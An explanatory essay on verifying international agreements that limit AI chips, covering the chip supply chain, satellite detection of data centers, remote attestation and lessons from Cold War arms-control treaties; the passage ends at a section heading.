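# Verification and monitoring in the governance of computing hardware

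## AI chips, rival states and the tools for checking them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized computer chips, and researchers have proposed that states could restrain its development by agreeing on rules for those chips. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept such rules without a way to check what the other does with its hardware. Research on verification and monitoring examines what data the two sides would have to exchange for these checks and how much intrusion an inspected state would tolerate.

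Suppose country B wants to know whether its rival, country A, is keeping its word about a large data center in A. The center's chips could send signed statements about themselves (which software they run, roughly where they are) to a body that A and B chose together. Or B's intelligence service could break into the center's network and copy much the same information without A's knowledge. Even if B learned the same facts either way, A might sign a treaty providing for the first method and expel diplomats over the second.

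Agreed reporting differs from intrusion partly in what else the access exposes. A can read the list of reported items before agreeing, and it can demand the same reports from B. An intruder inside the network is not limited to a list. The access that shows which software a chip runs may also lead to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, and perhaps to a way of sabotaging the machines. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier verification methods had to avoid leaks that created serious security risks, and that the AI industry has many secrets that could leak. They count national intelligence among the useful ways of checking on a rival, since a state may be able to do it alone, but rate it "more adversarial" and harder for third parties to verify.

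B still has reasons to prefer the break-in. If A is dishonest, it knows what its chips report and therefore which machines to tamper with, but it cannot easily deceive a spy it has not noticed. The same type of data can also be collected openly or secretly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe two ways to monitor electricity use, one with measuring devices and one with grid data obtained through espionage.

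### Why chips are a practical object of control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-center-grade chips for AI work, which excludes the processors in phones and laptops. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images and researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010. Google and Amazon design other types of their own. Training means adjusting a model's weights using large amounts of data. For the most advanced models, it takes thousands of chips working together for months, which is roughly Baker and colleagues' threshold for "large-scale" use.

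These chips sit in AI data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of them, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that run specialized AI hardware with a common owner or operator. The largest it knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Its computing hardware alone draws 1,246 megawatts, more than enough to power a city like San Diego, and can do as much computation as about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as the unit of comparison. Including cooling and other overhead, the 99 sites in the database have a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

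Sastry and colleagues give the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone who has data, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it, but chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count. Running thousands of them also takes a building and a power supply that are hard to hide.

The supply chain is also very narrow, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists its bottlenecks. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory. The fast stacked memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of that packaging and memory in 2025, but only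 about 12% of advanced logic production. New AI chips would therefore be easier to count at the packaging lines than at the wafer stage, where most production is for other kinds of chips.

China is building its own supply chain, which could eventually undermine this argument but is small for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply of stacked memory is 73 times that of its Chinese competitor Huawei in 2026, and projects that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's lead in computing per unit of memory to grow over that period.

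Outsiders can learn a good deal about a large site without anyone's permission. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, on a campus in Inner Mongolia, analysts judged from satellite images that one building was running by June 2025, because the fans on its cooling towers showed the colored smears of motion, and that a second was running by May 2026, partly because cars had appeared out front. From the cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on the chips, they put the campus at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100s by August 2026. Such power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so there is about an 80% chance that the true figure is between roughly 120 and 240 megawatts.

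Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites cannot reliably detect sites smaller than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, though they concede that the figure rests on a single analysis. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable external cooling. They report that of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner but placed only 15% in identified facilities, though it searched only for large sites.

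For arms control, the more serious gap is in knowing what a building's computers are used for. Fans and power lines show that a building is busy, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. A state may see a rival's building clearly from orbit and still not know whether the rival is training a forbidden model there. To find out, it needs data from inside the building, obtained with or without the rival's consent.

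### Export controls and agreements

Export controls, which one state imposes by itself, now keep AI chips from crossing certain borders. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China without China's consent and without placing a matching limit on American data centers. An agreement, by contrast, binds both sides, with each giving something up and gaining a right to check on the other.

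Export controls also need verification. Ansari points out that they depend on information they do not provide, such as where a chip goes after the sale, whether a middleman diverts it through a third country, and whether a barred customer rents the same computing power through the cloud. These gaps have led to interest in technical checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates several by how invasive they are. It classes remote video tours of a data center, with an auditor directing the camera, as relatively invasive, and a test that infers a chip's location from its response delay as not invasive. The paper also proposes that checks first tried on exports could support future international agreements.

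This makes sense as engineering. It is less clear that the host would be as tolerant in one setting as in the other, because a rating of invasiveness doesn't account for who ordered the check. A government could well resent a harmless location test that a rival made a condition of a sale, yet accept a more invasive test that it had negotiated and could apply in return.

If export controls worked well enough, an international agreement might be unnecessary. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that with strict chip controls and very strong security around model weights, the United States could keep its lead and govern frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term. They study verification for the case where that does not hold. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could also change export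 controls. If the seller's government could verify how buyers use exported chips, it might be able to replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules.

As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten found eight proposals detailed enough to compare, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that international efforts were still conceptual or in early negotiations. Domestic law offers little experience with checking either, since Ansari found no independent technical check in the European Union, the United States or Britain on the computing figures that developers report. Evidence on how states would respond to hardware checks therefore has to come from the proposals, the export rules, and older treaties on nuclear and other arms.

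### The tools inside a chip

The proposals draw on several standard tools from computer security. The lowest layer is firmware, the software that a device keeps in its own memory and runs before anything else. A graphics card's firmware, for example, sets the fan speed before the operating system loads. Inspectors care about firmware because someone who alters it may be able to falsify the chip's reports.

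A checker can compare hashes to tell whether firmware has changed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likens to a fingerprint. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives 64 that begin 185f8db3. It should take an infeasible amount of computing to work back from a hash to an input that produces it, or to find two different inputs with the same hash, although such pairs must exist because there are more possible files than hashes. If the function meets these requirements, a match with the hash of an approved firmware version means that the two files are the same, but it does not show whether the approved version was sound.

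A hash alone does not show who sent it, so a device also needs a pair of keys, which are numbers. The owner signs with the private key, which stays secret, and gives the public key to anyone who wants to check the signature. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 2, the owner raises it to the seventh power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the digital signature. A checker raises 29 to the third power, which gives 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, the original message. If someone had changed the message to 3 in transit, the checker would still have gotten 2 from the signature and noticed the mismatch. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long because anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can also work out the private key.

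According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature shows where a message came from and that nobody altered it, but it does not keep the message secret. Strictly, it shows only that the sender had the key. Scher and Thiergart regard the possible theft of a chip's private key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because someone who extracted the key could sign false locations in the chip's name.

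A host could replay a genuine signature that the device made earlier. To prevent this, the checker sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the device must include in what it signs. Most of the definitions in NIST's *nonce* entry require only that the value not repeat. Between rivals, it should also be impossible to predict, because otherwise the host could collect signed answers in advance and then alter the machine.

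Secure boot uses signatures to check a device's software as it starts. Code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip checks the signature on the firmware, the firmware checks the next layer of software, and start-up halts if a check fails. A phone with an altered copy of its operating system, for example, will not start. Related functions are already widely used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Google, which remotely checks that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised. Remote attestation, which is central to many arms control proposals, is a check of this type.

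Attestation would be of little use to a state that also had to hand over its models. The proposals therefore use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents stay hidden even from whoever administers the machine. A hospital could use one to analyze patient records on a rented server without showing them to the cloud company. Nvidia offers this on its GPUs as Confidential Computing, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could use it to test an AI model. Only code that both had approved would run, and neither would see the other's sensitive data.

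The host's main fear is a backdoor, which NIST defines as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system. A router has one if its maker left in a maintenance password and never told the customer. CNAS maintains that checks on chips require neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. That is right in principle, since all the tools above can work with fully public designs. In practice, the host largely has to trust the hardware. A chip with a published reporting function looks the same from the outside whether or not it has a second, hidden one, and Baker and colleagues list matching a finished chip against its published design as an unsolved problem. A state that buys its chips from a rival's industry may therefore suspect that the agreed channel contains a secret one.

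The inspecting state, by contrast, worries that the host will defeat the tools. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a host government would be. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to spread widely enough, and judges that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count computations, are among the least mature.

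## What arms control means by monitoring and by verification

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, the former US arms control official Edward Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation in an agreement, and verification as a judgment, made at the political level, on whether a party is complying with that obligation. He adds that in popular usage people often call both "verification". Even a perfect on-chip meter would give an inspecting state only a number. Officials would still have to decide whether the number was consistent with the treaty, and what to do if it was not.

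The separation between monitoring and verification affects what inspectors may report. Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow, inspection teams could identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Ifft explains that this makes their work in the field less confrontational, and that a judgment may need information from all sources, not only what one team saw on one day. A body that checked reports from chips would have the same difficulty. If 300 of a data center's 10,000 chips stopped sending reports, the body could say that they had stopped. The cause might be burnt-out circuit boards or a secret training run, and a government would need other evidence to decide which.

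Some official definitions are wider. In a United Nations (2007) report, experts from 16 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that verification "involves the collection, collation and analysis of information" to judge whether a party is complying. This definition makes monitoring part of verification. Like Ifft, the experts held that the states that joined the treaty are ultimately responsible for assessing compliance, even where an international body has a mandate to verify.

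### From treaty text to response

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, breaks the process into five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. The same components would apply to a treaty on chips, such as one that banned countries from training any model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

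The treaty language sets that limit. It can also add rules mainly to make checking easier, such as a ban on interfering with data collection, a duty to keep restricted weapons at named sites, or an exchange of data. An AI treaty could require countries to keep every large group of chips in a registered building. The inspecting state would then not have to prove what an unregistered cluster was computing, because the cluster's existence would itself break the rules.

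Monitoring collects data, which for computing hardware might be satellite images, inspectors' counts and signed reports from the chips. In the analysis stage, specialists judge which data are reliable and compare sources. They might notice that the reports show the chips in one hall as idle while the hall's cooling towers run at full power. More data can help explain such a discrepancy, but the Congressional Research Service warns that unreliable or inconsistent data can also make it harder to explain, and that some uncertainty will remain regardless.

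Evaluation is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Leaders decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation and whether the violation matters. The treaty's wording may not settle whether a violation occurred. For example, if a company stopped training a model just below the limit and then resumed under a new name, the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether that was one training run or two. The United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. A treaty can meet this standard even if some small violations go undetected. Whether it does also depends on how quickly cheating would give the cheater an advantage, which is hard to estimate for AI.

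If the leaders conclude that the other side has broken the rules, resolution begins. They can raise the matter privately or in a commission that the treaty set up, adjust their own forces or, in the extreme, leave the treaty. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, recommend using the commissions early and, where possible, in confidence, because accusations can become fixed policy once a dispute is public. They draw this lesson from the 2019 collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after each side had accused the other of cheating.

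Signed chip reports belong to the monitoring stage, and a third party that checked them would do part of the analysis. Governments would still be responsible for evaluation and resolution.

### What a treaty needs and what a spy wants

The same report distinguishes the verification value of information from its intelligence value. Information has verification value if it helps to show whether a state is meeting a particular obligation. It has intelligence value if it shows anything useful about a rival, including weapons that no treaty limits. The information a treaty requires is usually narrower and more specific than intelligence. In the imaginary chip treaty, the number of operations in a training run would have verification value. The model's design and the names of the company's customers would have intelligence value but would do little to show whether the run exceeded the limit.

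One measurement can have both kinds of value. A chip's location shows whether it is in a registered building, and it also shows a rival's air force where the building is. (For the largest sites, this gives away little, as satellites have already found them.)

Governments openly want the extra information. In 2007, members of Congress urged the United States to keep the verification rules of START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, partly because the rules were "giving insight into Russia's arsenal of nuclear weapons". Two years later, Senator Jon Kyl noted that each country would lose a significant source of information about the other's nuclear forces when the treaty lapsed. A host therefore has reason to suspect that inspectors want to see more than the treaty requires.

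Under these definitions, calling a chip scheme "verification, not monitoring" is ambiguous. If the speaker means that the scheme judges compliance without collecting data, the claim is false, because any scheme that uses chips' reports on themselves is collecting data. More often, the speaker probably means that the host has agreed to the collection, rather than a rival doing it in secret.

These two contrasts are independent. A government can use a spy's report to judge whether a treaty partner is complying, and it can use data obtained openly under a treaty to plan an attack. The dispute over chips is about agreed versus secret collection, and the words "verification" and "monitoring" do not by themselves distinguish the two.

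### How spy satellites became acceptable

Reconnaissance satellites blur even the line between agreed and secret collection. Arms control treaties call a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which operate from outside the other country's territory, "national technical means" of verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and Russia would run them without any treaty because they supply basic intelligence, whereas on-site inspections happen only if a treaty provides for them.

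The Soviet Union at first considered American photographic satellites espionage but later changed its view, according to *Technology and politics*, a chapter published in the mid-1980s by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 plane that was photographing their missile sites. When the United States began launching photographic satellites, Moscow said they violated international law and were in essence no different from the planes. The Americans often compared outer space to the high seas, which are open to everyone, while the Soviets preferred to compare it to airspace, which belongs to the country below.

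In 1963, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to reconnaissance satellites without an official explanation. SIPRI considers the most likely reason to be that Moscow had realized satellites would be as useful to it as to Washington. American discretion probably helped too. From 1961 until President Carter acknowledged the practice in 1978, US officials did not publicly admit to photographing Soviet territory from space, so Soviet leaders were under less pressure to respond. It also mattered that satellites are hard to thwart, since a state must either attack them physically or rely on elaborate camouflage that often fails.

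The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against missiles, formalized this tolerance. In Article XII, each side agrees to use its national technical means in keeping with generally recognized principles of international law, not to interfere with the other's means when they operate in that way, and not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

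Neither side could lawfully blind the satellites that checked the treaty any longer, or cover a forbidden radar when a satellite was due overhead. In return, each could check on the other without admitting foreign inspectors. Mayhew and colleagues recount that American and Soviet negotiators had earlier discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The treaty they concluded in 1963 did not ban underground tests and relied on national technical means. The ABM Treaty and its companion, the 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles known as SALT I, also relied on national technical means.

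Both 1972 agreements banned concealment but did not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, according to the text of SALT I in a collection from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. If an AI treaty copied this clause, a company could keep an existing enclosure that hid its cooling equipment from satellites, but could not build a new one to hide it.

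None of these treaties defined national technical means. SIPRI reports that the Americans did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems, and feared that an incomplete list would leave any system left off it unprotected. American negotiators believed that the Soviets did not want to legitimize US listening posts in third countries. Leaving the term undefined avoided a long argument and made room for new technology, but it also let each side decide which of the other's activities the treaty protected.

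Moscow used that freedom to keep a reservation about satellite intelligence. A Soviet article on space law argued in 1979 that if a state used its satellites to gather intelligence beyond what monitoring a treaty required, "this activity must be regarded as unlawful". In practice, nobody could separate the two uses. Photographs taken to check a treaty also showed parts of missile bases that the treaty did not cover, and the satellites that took them were among the most important sources for American nuclear target planning.

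Satellite observation under the ABM Treaty was therefore a mixed case. The host knew about it, had promised not to interfere with it and had the same right in return. But the host did not choose what the cameras recorded and never saw the pictures. The Soviet Union accepted this method despite its great intelligence value, which suggests that a host may tolerate broad collection if it can observe its rival in the same way and could not easily prevent the collection anyway. Neither condition clearly holds for reports from inside a chip. A host can disconnect a chip, and if only one side designs the chips, the other has reason to doubt that both sides can collect equally well.

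### The dispute over missile telemetry

Intercepting missile telemetry, which the host could easily block, caused much more trouble. Telemetry is the data about its own performance that a missile transmits to engineers on the ground during a test flight, and each superpower listened to the other's. SALT II, a treaty that the two sides negotiated in the late 1970s and the United States never ratified, restricted the throw-weight of missiles, roughly the load they can carry. Telemetry was a good way to measure throw-weight, but it also helped to estimate a missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit and which military planners very much wanted to know.

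The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could pick up. Encrypting a signal is far easier than hiding a missile silo. The sender combines the data with a secret key used only once. SIPRI notes that even the most powerful computers cannot then recover the message.

US officials disagreed about what to ask for. The CIA, which had spent heavily on listening satellites, wanted a total ban on encrypting telemetry. Others in the government thought the United States might want to encrypt telemetry from some of its own tests. The compromise in SALT II allowed each side to transmit telemetry however it liked, encrypted or not, except where deliberately denying the data would impede verification of the treaty.

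This wording required the two sides to agree on which data verification needed, and they never did. The Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, declared in 1979 that Moscow would not encrypt anything essential. American newspapers later reported that the Soviets had encrypted all the telemetry from several tests of a new missile, and in January 1984 President Reagan accused them of breaking the understanding. When the Americans complained in the treaty's joint commission, the Soviets reportedly asked them to specify which data they needed and which they believed were missing. A precise answer would have shown Moscow how American agencies collected and analyzed the signals, and the limits of their abilities.

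SIPRI identified three options: ban encryption, avoid limits that only telemetry could check, or agree on what each side had to leave readable. Later treaties relied on agreed exchange rather than interception alone. START and its successor, New START, both had provisions on exchanging telemetry from missile tests, though New START required the parties to share only some of it. With an agreed exchange, the state testing the missile knew exactly what it was sharing, and the inspecting state did not have to explain how well it could intercept telemetry.

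The SALT II argument is a better guide to AI chips than the satellite bargain is. The parties to a treaty would most need to know what a data center's chips are computing. That information is carried in electronic signals that the owner can easily encrypt, and usually already does for commercial reasons. If the treaty required owners to leave readable "whatever verification requires", the parties would probably have the SALT II argument again. A fixed list of reported items would avoid much of it, though the parties would have to foresee what they need and revise the list as training methods change.

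### When a state may use its own intelligence

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. Its negotiators had to decide whether information that a state had gathered by its own means could justify an inspection. Countries without satellites complained that those with them had an unfair advantage. The American delegation replied, in Ifft's account, that verification was a collaborative search for the truth to which every country could contribute.

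After what Ifft calls "some vigorous debate", the drafters allowed information from national means, with restrictions. A request for an on-site inspection may draw on the treaty's shared sensor network. It may also use information from national means if that information is relevant and technical, and if the state obtained it in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law. A seismic record from a country's own stations would presumably qualify. An informer's account would be hard to classify as technical, and a host state could argue that data from a break-in were obtained unlawfully. The wording about generally recognized principles comes from the ABM Treaty, and parties can still argue about what those principles allow.

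Secret information is also difficult to use because intelligence services do not want to disclose their sources and methods, so they often cannot show others the evidence for their conclusions. As a compromise, Ifft suggests that states point international inspectors to a suspicious place without explaining how they know about it, but he concedes that such hints are less credible. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States promised UN inspectors incriminating information about Iraqi weapons but failed to provide it. Ifft writes that either the United States released only part of what it had or the information did not exist.

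This reduces the advantage of breaking into a rival's data center. An intruder may learn the truth about a forbidden training run, and its own government may act on it. But to persuade allies or an international body, that government would have to admit to the intrusion and would probably lose the access. The accused state could still claim that the intruder planted the evidence. A signed report that both sides had agreed to in advance would be much easier to show to others.

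### New START after its expiry

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. Each side collected information about the other both through agreed measures and on its own. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, lists among the treaty's measures short-notice inspections of nuclear bases, regular exchanges of data, exhibitions of new weapons and an obligation not to interfere with the other side's national technical means. In the first 11 months, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

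Inspections, the agreed part, stopped first. The United States and Russia suspended them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and could not agree on how to resume them. In August 2022, Russia prohibited inspections of its sites, citing difficulties with its own access to American ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. President Putin then suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. Inspections never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

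From then on, the United States used satellites and its other national technical means to monitor whether Russia kept its declared commitment to the limits, according to a later Congressional Research Service paper. US conclusions became vaguer. In a compliance report cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States judged that Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Short-notice inspections had been used partly to check how many warheads a missile carried, which is difficult to see from orbit.

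New START expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep to the central limits informally for a year. Russia's foreign minister said that his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. On November 19, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia has a right to inspections under New START, and the treaty's ban on interfering with each other's satellites has also lapsed.

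A host can thus end agreed collection when relations worsen, which is when the inspecting state most wants the data. Chip reports would have the same weakness, since a government could order its data centers to stop sending them. The other side would notice if thousands of chips suddenly stopped reporting, and the UN experts remarked that suspicions may arise when a state takes part in verification only partially or reluctantly. But an inspecting state still has good reason to keep some means of monitoring of its own.

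### Watching data centers from outside

For AI, those means would start with satellites and public records. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that about 3 million of the world's frontier AI chips are at known addresses, though Epoch AI has traced far more of them to an owner. Of the 4.5 million chips it has not traced to an owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster, though it is very unlikely that one owner has them all.

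Analysts find data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power and could fit into a building of 2,000 square meters. It would also need large cooling towers, which would stand out because only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have one. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of air-cooled units found on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets.

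The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. In the test behind it, an image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could be considerably lower. But nobody was trying to hide these buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively concealed its facilities, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

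Whether this blind spot matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above a specific size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations per day. A site of that size, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would exceed the strictest limit in three days but would need about eight years to exceed the loosest. Satellites might well find any site that could quickly exceed a limit of 10²⁷, but a site with 1,000 H100s, probably invisible from orbit, could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a month.

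A closer look requires either cooperation or intrusion. Aircraft and drones provide sharper images than satellites, but they need access to the host's airspace. Electricity records can show the steady consumption typical of a data center, but the utility has to share them. An AI agreement modeled on the ABM Treaty, in which both sides left satellites alone and did not hide their cooling towers, would help to find large sites but not to determine what they are used for.

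Such a treaty should also define national technical means, because leaving the term undefined, as earlier treaties did, would be more dangerous with computers. Satellites could be judged by whether they stayed outside the other country's territory, but that test doesn't work for a hacker who sits at home while running code inside a rival's data center. SIPRI observed that states did not generally recognize the interception of electronic communications as a legitimate national technical means, with a narrow exception for missile telemetry. Without a definition, one side could still claim that the treaty protected its break-ins, and the other could try to justify jamming a satellite.

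### Five questions for any scheme

Asking how a particular scheme works is more useful than asking whether it is called "monitoring" or "verification", because those labels do not distinguish acceptable schemes from unacceptable ones. The older cases suggest five questions.

1. Did the host consent? Consent can cover a whole category of observation, as with satellites, or each item of data, as with exchanged telemetry. It also matters whether the host could have refused, and whether it received the same right in return.

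2. Does the scheme collect only what it needs to check the agreed claim? A count of operations is enough to check a limit on operations. A full record of everything a chip did would also check the limit, but most of its additional value would be to a spy.

3. Can the host inspect what leaves? A state that hands over a telemetry recording can examine it first. The Soviet Union had no such opportunity with American satellite photographs, and the victim of a break-in usually does not know that anything has left.

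4. Who gets the raw data? The test-ban treaty's sensors send their measurements to an international center in Vienna, which makes them available to all member states, while satellite images normally stay with the country that took them. For chips, the raw records could go to the inspecting state or to a third party that passes on only a conclusion. If they go to a third party, the host has to trust that it will not leak them or share them with a rival, as the critics of some international inspectorates have alleged.

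5. Can the device also disable the chip? A satellite can photograph a missile but cannot stop it from launching. Hardware that reports on a chip could also contain a switch that turns the chip off, and four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include kill switches. A host might accept the reporting and still refuse the switch, because a rival who gained control of it could shut down the host's data centers in a crisis.

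## What remote attestation proves, and to whom

Companies already use remote attestation for everyday security. A bank's server, for example, may refuse to deal with another computer until that computer has shown that nobody has altered its software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the common vocabulary. Usually called RFC 9334, it comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It defines roles and messages and leaves the exact formats to others.

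In remote attestation, a device called the attester reports on itself, a verifier checks the report, and a relying party acts on the result. Under a treaty on AI chips, the attester would be a chip in the host state's data center, the verifier a third party that both states had accepted, and the relying party the inspecting state.

### From start-up to a signed result

A computer starts in layers. Code that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory loads a small program called a bootloader, which then loads the operating system. In measured boot, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. D'Onghia and Lioy explain in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) that measured boot, unlike secure boot, never halts the machine. It does leave a record of these hashes, which an outsider can later use to judge the machine.

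Many computers keep this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. If a register holds the value R and the next hash is m, the TPM replaces R with H(R ‖ m), the hash of the two values joined together. If the register starts at zero, a bootloader with hash m₁ and an operating system with hash m₂ leave it at H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂). An altered operating system has a different hash, so it leaves a different value. It cannot restore the approved value once it is running, because the bootloader has already recorded its hash and finding an input that would reverse the change is computationally infeasible.

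Nothing measures the bottom layer, so outsiders have to take the manufacturer's word for it.

To request a report, the verifier sends the device a nonce. The device combines the nonce with its measurements and signs them, producing a signed report that RFC 9334 calls "evidence". According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an Nvidia GPU creates a new attestation key each time it starts and signs the public half with a permanent identity key embedded in the chip.

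The verifier also has to know whose key it is looking at, so the manufacturer supplies an endorsement, typically a certificate stating that the matching private key exists only inside one of its chips. That endorsement may cover too many machines. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. Under a treaty, if any genuine chip could answer, the host could keep a few compliant machines to answer for the rest, so the verifier would need a register of individual keys.

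The verifier then appraises the measurements by comparing them with reference values, the hashes of approved software. For an Nvidia GPU, the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads the expected hashes for those versions from Nvidia and checks that each measurement matches. After the comparison, it signs an attestation result, which can be a yes or no or a list of findings. The inspecting state only has to recognize the verifier's signature, not those of Nvidia, Huawei and every other chipmaker.

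A positive result therefore depends on three checks, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists: the signature leads back to the manufacturer, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh. If all three succeed, the relying party has evidence that the remote machine started with approved software on genuine hardware. The chip's signature alone is not enough, because "the Attester cannot, by signing, make a measurement true" (*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, 2026). The same paper reports a gap in how Veraison, an open-source verifier, ensured that TPM evidence was fresh, so the checking software needs scrutiny as well as the chip.

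A fresh nonce shows only when the device signed its report. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the device may have taken its measurements long before. If a chip started on Monday and answers a nonce on Thursday, it must have signed on Thursday, but the hashes still describe Monday's start-up. If the host exploited a flaw on Tuesday to alter the running firmware, the report would not show the change. The verifier could require a restart before an important check, or the parties could agree on software that keeps taking measurements while the machine runs.

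### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for a result to reach the relying party, here the inspecting state. In the passport model, the chip sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which the host presents to the inspecting state. The state sees the result but not the evidence behind it. In the background-check model, the chip gives its evidence to the inspecting state, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result.

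In the passport model, only the verifier sees the raw evidence. In the background-check model, the evidence reaches the verifier through the inspecting state, which can copy it unless the host has encrypted it for the verifier. A host would normally prefer the passport model when the inspecting state is a rival.

In the passport model, the host carries the result, so it could obtain a good result, alter the chip and present the result a week later. An expiry date limits this, and so does a second nonce from the inspecting state, which the chip has to sign when the host presents the result. The host could also hold back a bad result. Under RFC 9334, the relying party does not consider a device compliant until it has seen a valid result. A treaty could copy that rule and count a missing result as a failed one.

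RFC 9334 also lets one party play several roles. An inspecting state could be both verifier and relying party, and would then receive every detail directly from its rival's chips. The treaty has to put a neutral body between the two states, because attestation technology doesn't provide one.

### An example with 10,000 chips

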